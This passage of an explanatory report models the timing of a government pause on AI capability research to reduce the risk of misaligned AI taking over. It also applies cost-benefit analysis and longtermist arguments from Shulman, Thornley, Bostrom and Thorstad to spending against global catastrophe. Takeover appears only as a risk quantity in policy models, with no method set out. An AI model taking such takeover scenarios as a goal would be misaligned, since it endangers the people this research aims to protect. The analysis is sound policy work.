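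| Cheapest plan at the fitted productivity: learn for 7.5 months, then 40% for safety | 1.00 | 8% | 52% | 4.1% |

At the fitted productivity, the second plan slightly exceeds the monthly ceiling, although its total risk is only 9%. The third plan saves customers a lot, but only if the government can be confident that safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. Better evidence about productivity would therefore be valuable even if it did not directly improve safety, because it would show whether the cheaper plan is good enough.

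Learning first also depends on early knowledge remaining useful. If half of it stops being useful during takeoff, the plan to learn first needs productivity slightly above the fitted value.

A ceiling on the monthly hazard can even be a reason to pause later. Suppose again that productivity triples and half the knowledge fades, and that the government allows a total hazard of 0.15 a month. The pause again moves the capability research compute to safety, and afterwards safety research returns to its usual 5%. A 12-month pause then keeps the hazard below the ceiling only if it begins between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier pause produces too little lasting knowledge to protect the final models, and a later one begins after the hazard has already exceeded the ceiling. The best date in that range is month 13.5, which leaves a total risk of 32%. Without the ceiling, the best date is month 9.2,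 which leaves 27%, so limiting the hazard in every month raises the total risk in this case.

### How much the result depends on the example

Gan's papers are working papers whose numbers are based on one group's judgments. The AI Futures Project offered its 18 months and 75% only as an example and says it is highly uncertain about how fast takeoff will be and how hard alignment is. Other estimates of the risk are much lower. Gan cites a forecasting group that gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%.

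A lower risk makes the pause less valuable but does not change the best date. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the pause lowers it to 3% at the start and to 13% in month 15. The gain from pausing early instead of late shrinks from 35 percentage points to 10.

A more serious problem is that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Researchers can count papers or test whether a method finds a planted fault, but neither measures how much a month of work reduces the chance of losing control of a future system. Amodei thinks there is an enormous amount to learn from current models. If he is right, an early pause could teach researchers a great deal. The best time to pause depends most on whether those lessons would still apply to much stronger models, and studying today's models can answer only part of that question.

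The main model represents the rival only as a fixed limit of 12 months. A real rival might respond to a pause by speeding up, slowing down or stealing more. The risk of theft is another reason to pause early, since the models available to steal are weaker then and companies could use the time to improve their security.

A rival might also agree to pause, which could allow a pause of more than a year. In an example from Gan's paper on agreements, two countries can sustain a joint pause for about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much. The pause can't last indefinitely because compute keeps growing. At the start, the weaker country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up, but two years later it would need less than six, which leaves the other side little time to react. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is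 serious, and then negotiate. A pause near the end of takeoff would leave much less time for negotiations.

The model is also about a laboratory that follows the rules. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that one company slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule for all companies, because its competitors slow down only partly. A company that wants an early pause may therefore have to wait for a government to impose one, and every month of takeoff before then makes the pause less useful.

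An early pause in this model would still come later than a pause today, because month 0 is when AI fully automates coding. In August 2026, the median estimates of the AI Futures Project's members for that date ranged from 2027 to 2030. A slowdown before month 0 would delay the start of takeoff more than it would lengthen takeoff itself, and it might use up some of the lead over China. Some members thought that starting an aggressive slowdown immediately would be clearly good, while others thought it would be neutral or only slightly good. All of them wanted the government to try a moderate slowdown immediately, so that officials and companies would know how to carry out a stricter one when takeoff began.

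## What a government should pay to act sooner

A government can use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether acting sooner against a catastrophe is worth the cost. A transport agency uses the same method before it pays for crash barriers, comparing their cost with the value of the lives they would save.

### The cost of an earlier start

If a government would carry out a plan anyway, the extra cost of starting sooner is much less than the cost of the plan. Suppose the plan costs $10 billion, whether the government pays now or in five years. At 4% interest, it could set aside $8.2 billion today and have $10 billion in five years. That $8.2 billion is the present value of the later payment, so paying now costs about $1.8 billion more.

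The 4% matches the 20-year rate that the White House budget office, OMB (2026), publishes for comparing the costs of purchases. OMB does not intend that rate for benefit-cost analysis of public investment. OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, uses a higher rate of 7% in *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*.

Acting sooner may cost the government more than interest. Hurrying can raise the plan's price, for instance if the government has to outbid others for scarce specialists. The government also gives up the option value of waiting, because it may pay for a plan it would later have found unnecessary.

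| Assumptions | Extra cost of starting five years sooner |
|---|---|
| Interest at 4% | $1.8 billion |
| Interest at 7% | $2.9 billion |
| Interest at 4%, and hurrying raises the price by 10% | $2.8 billion |
| Interest at 4%, and a 20% chance of learning in time that the plan is unnecessary | $3.4 billion |
| Interest at 4%, with both the higher price and the chance of learning | $4.4 billion |

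These figures are for a single payment. A programme that costs $1 billion a year for ever has a present value of $26 billion at a 4% discount rate. Starting it five years sooner adds $4.6 billion, because the government pays for five more years.

### The test for one country

Starting sooner is worth its cost if

fall in probability × value of avoiding the catastrophe > extra cost of the earlier start

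The gain from getting the amplification method in 10 years instead of 15 is 1.8 percentage points. A tenth of that, to allow for the chance that the plan fails or was never needed, is 0.18 points.

American agencies use the value of a statistical life to value the lives at stake. If people would pay an average of $1,420 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, that value is $14.2 million. This figure is the current official one in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes. The United States had 341.8 million people in July 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026).

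If the catastrophe would kill everyone, lowering its probability by 0.18 percentage points saves about 615,000 American lives on average, worth $8.7 trillion. Starting earlier costs $1.8 billion, or about $5 per American. It would pass a cost-benefit test even if it saved only 126 lives on average.

This comparison overstates the benefit, because the government pays now and the benefit comes about 50 years later, when an average plan in the example finishes. Discounting makes the benefit much smaller. The last column of the table shows how far the 1.8 points could shrink before the test fails.

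| Discount rate for the benefit | Value of a 0.18-point fall | The test fails if the 1.8 points shrink to less than |
|---|---|---|
| None | $8.7 trillion | 1/49,000 |
| 4% | $1.2 trillion | 1/6,900 |
| 7%, also used for the cost | $0.3 trillion | 1/1,000 |

The discounted figures may be too low, because the value of a statistical life will probably keep rising. It has grown by 3.5% a year since 2012, including inflation. If that growth continued, it would cancel most of a 4% discount, and the benefit would be worth nearly $7 trillion. But many people now alive will have died of other causes by then, so a government that counts only current citizens should use a lower figure.

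Even a small country could justify paying the whole $1.8 billion. For a country of five million people with the same value of a statistical life, the benefit at a 4% discount rate is about $18 billion, ten times the cost. But every country would benefit no matter which one paid, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay.

### Counting only people now alive

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes. They address longtermists, who are particularly concerned with making humanity's long-term future go well and often base the case for prevention on future generations. Shulman and Thornley think the case is strong enough without appealing to future generations.

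They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. For the next 100 years, they use Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 17%

If the risk is constant, it would then be 1.85% per decade. The catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

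Shulman and Thornley propose measures including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear agreements and research on AI safety. They estimate a total cost of about $320 billion over a decade, which they round up and report as less than $400 billion. They expect the measures to lower the probability of a global catastrophe during that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

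The measures save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest official value when Shulman and Thornley did the calculation, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then discount this at 7% as if the whole benefit came at the end of the decade, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the measures pass the test even if benefits to everyone else are ignored.

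With their preferred estimate of a 0.5-point reduction, the benefits are more than five times the costs. If they also use a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

The weak point is the assumption that the measures would lower the probability of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley call this a low bar and defend it by asking readers to imagine 1,000 worlds like ours, in at least one of which the measures would prevent a catastrophe. This illustrates the figure but provides no evidence for it. In the cautious calculation, the measures fail the test if they lower the probability by less than about 0.06 percentage points, which leaves much less room for error than in the amplification example.

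Much of the difference arises because Shulman and Thornley count the full cost of their measures, while the amplification example includes only the extra cost of paying sooner. Many of their measures also work only while someone pays for them. Starting wastewater monitoring in 2027 instead of 2032 means paying for five more years of it, which costs much more than the interest on paying sooner.

### Counting future generations

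If future generations count equally, the benefit can be vastly larger. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that each second of delay in settling the surrounding group of galaxies would lose the potential for more than ten trillion lives, even if each star supported only ten billion biological humans. He concluded that developing technology safely matters far more than developing it quickly, despite the losses from delay.

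His reason is that galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, so lowering the risk of losing all of it by one percentage point is worth a delay of that length. By the same calculation, it would be worth waiting five years to lower the risk by one in 200 million.

A government that accepted this argument would pay almost any price to act sooner if it believed that would help. Shulman and Thornley consider this a serious problem. Such a government might build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, or cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk. Because voters would remove it from office, Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should ask governments for no more than cost-benefit analysis supports.

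They do let a government count, as an added benefit, what the many people who care about future generations would pay to protect them. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on measures that mainly help people in the future, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation.

Shulman and Thornley also argue that spending beyond this would lower existential risk only a little more, because the most effective measures already pass the ordinary test and each measure leaves less risk for the next to remove. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance and cut the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. Better monitoring would then halve the second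 chance but cut the total risk by only another 0.25 points.

This is plausible for pandemics, where many useful measures are cheap. It is less convincing for AI if the most effective measure is a long and expensive delay. Cost-benefit analysis might then support a much shorter delay than a longtermist would want.

### If other dangers remain

Bostrom assumes that humanity will have a very long future if it avoids this catastrophe. The philosopher David Thorstad points out that people who think existential risk is high should doubt this, because humanity may not last much longer if one danger goes away but others remain.

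Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses a simple model that he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century of human existence has the same value, v, and each century humanity has the same probability, r, of going extinct. If people survive this century, they gain its value and the chance of later ones, which together are worth v/r on average. Suppose they reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, leaving the risk in later centuries unchanged. Their chance of surviving this century rises by f × r, so the gain is

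f × r × v/r = f × v

The risk, r, cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Removing it completely is worth one century, which is a great deal but far less than the value in Bostrom's calculation.

Reducing the chance of a catastrophe by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the other dangers are greater. The table applies the model to the 0.18-point reduction from the earlier example, assuming that the plan removes one danger and leaves others in place.

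| Remaining risk per century | Average length of the future | Gain from a 0.18-point fall |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 years | 0.9 years |
| 1% | 10,000 years | 18 years |
| 0.1% | 100,000 years | 180 years |
| 0.01% | 1 million years | 1,800 years |

If the future were certain to last a billion years, the gain would be 1.8 million years.

Thorstad develops the objection in a later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*. Future centuries may be more valuable than this one, because more people may live in them and live better. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth half the value of the present century. If it grows with the square of that number, the same cut is worth 4.5 times the present century. Under the same assumption, cutting a 0.2% risk by a tenth would be worth nearly 50,000 times the present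 century, so growth raises the value of the cut far more when the risk is already low.

A lasting reduction in risk does not help much either unless it is nearly complete. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth, to 18%, in every future century would add five ninths of a century's value. Cutting it by 90%, to 2%, in every century would add 45 centuries' value.

### Will the danger pass?

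The best reply to Thorstad is that the risk may be high now but fall sharply later. He calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. New technologies have given humanity the power to destroy itself, but if it learns to control them, it may be fairly safe afterwards.

If the dangerous period lasts N centuries, including this one, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

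f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V

where V is the value of the safe future. The first part is always less than one century's value, so a very large gain has to come from the second. That requires a short dangerous period and a very low risk afterwards. The table shows the value, in centuries, of cutting a 20% risk by a tenth.

| Risk per century after the danger | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
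|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One will be safe after the weekend, so has good reason to concentrate on surviving it. The other would be safe after a year but will almost certainly die before then, so may do better to enjoy the time left.

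Thorstad doubts all three arguments he considers for a short dangerous period. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but he finds their accounts too vague to justify such a large fall in risk. More international unity would help, for example, because a government acting for all humanity would have more lives to protect. But China and India each already have more than 15% of the world's people, so the number of lives their governments protect would rise less than sevenfold.

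Another argument comes from an early version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work on growth, in which richer societies spend more on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments, but he raises three objections. Risk in the model comes from consumption, while the most worrying dangers come from technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also direct them towards it. Finally, societies in the model spend the best possible amount on safety, which real societies do not. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later model, the hazard depends on technology, which answers the first objection but not the other two.

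The third argument is that humanity will be safer once people live on several planets. Thorstad agrees that this would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but those are a tiny part of the risk. An AI system that had taken control of Earth, or terrorists with an engineered disease, could probably reach Mars too.

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, because the question is too large for his paper. But that possibility is the most important one for a plan to make AI safe. If people could use a well-controlled superintelligence to prevent wars and pandemics, a plan that removed the risk from AI would also reduce those other risks. His objection is much stronger against a plan to deflect one asteroid, because that plan would leave every other danger unchanged.

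In his 2022 paper, Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis "probably false", but even a small chance that it is true greatly raises the average length of the future. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.01% per century once the plan succeeds, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%. The average length of the future is then about 100,000 years, and the 0.18-point fall in risk is worth about 180 years instead of 0.9. The gain stays below two years only if the chance of the safe future is below about 0.06%. Thorstad's arguments are a reason to doubt the hypothesis, but hardly strong enough to justify a probability that low.

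None of this affects the ordinary cost-benefit test, which counts only the lives the catastrophe would end. Thorstad accepts that some measures may be worth paying for because they benefit people alive today.

### The evidence for the probabilities

Humanity has never gone extinct, so nobody can estimate the risk by counting past cases. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) instead takes the judgements of scientists and philosophers and converts them to yearly probabilities of extinction. These probabilities range from about 0.07% to 1.5%, or from 7% to 77% over a century.

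The paper finds that halving human-made risks for the next 100 years adds 35 to 49 years to humanity's expected survival across this range, close to the 50 years in Thorstad's simple model. Both calculations assume that the risk later returns to its old level, so their agreement is expected and isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

Estimates for a single danger vary almost as much. Shulman and Thornley quote a range of 0.02% to 0.5% a year for one route to nuclear war between the United States and Russia. They also note that machine learning researchers gave very different answers to slightly different survey questions. Their own 17% combines three estimates by the same person, so it does not represent wider agreement.

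The evidence about what a plan would achieve is even weaker. The 1.8 points come from an example in which Benson-Tilsen chose the lengths of the research stages. The earlier start would pass the test even if the true gain were thousands of times smaller, so the result depends mainly on whether the head start lowers the risk at all. If it has a 55% chance of lowering the probability of catastrophe by 1.8 points and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount, it still lowers the probability by 0.18 points on average. At even odds, the average gain is zero, and the head start isn't worth paying for at any price.

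Because the test is so easy to pass, it is also a poor way to choose between plans. With a 4% discount rate, a five-year head start on a $10 billion plan passes if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in 380,000. Nobody can detect an effect that small, so supporters of almost any plan could claim it. A government with many such proposals needs evidence of progress that it can check sooner, such as whether earlier funding would speed up an unfinished technology.

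There is better evidence about smaller disasters. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have happened about once a century, and Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year. They expect the pandemic measures they propose to cost less and to lower the chance by more, so a government could justify those measures without estimating the risk of extinction.
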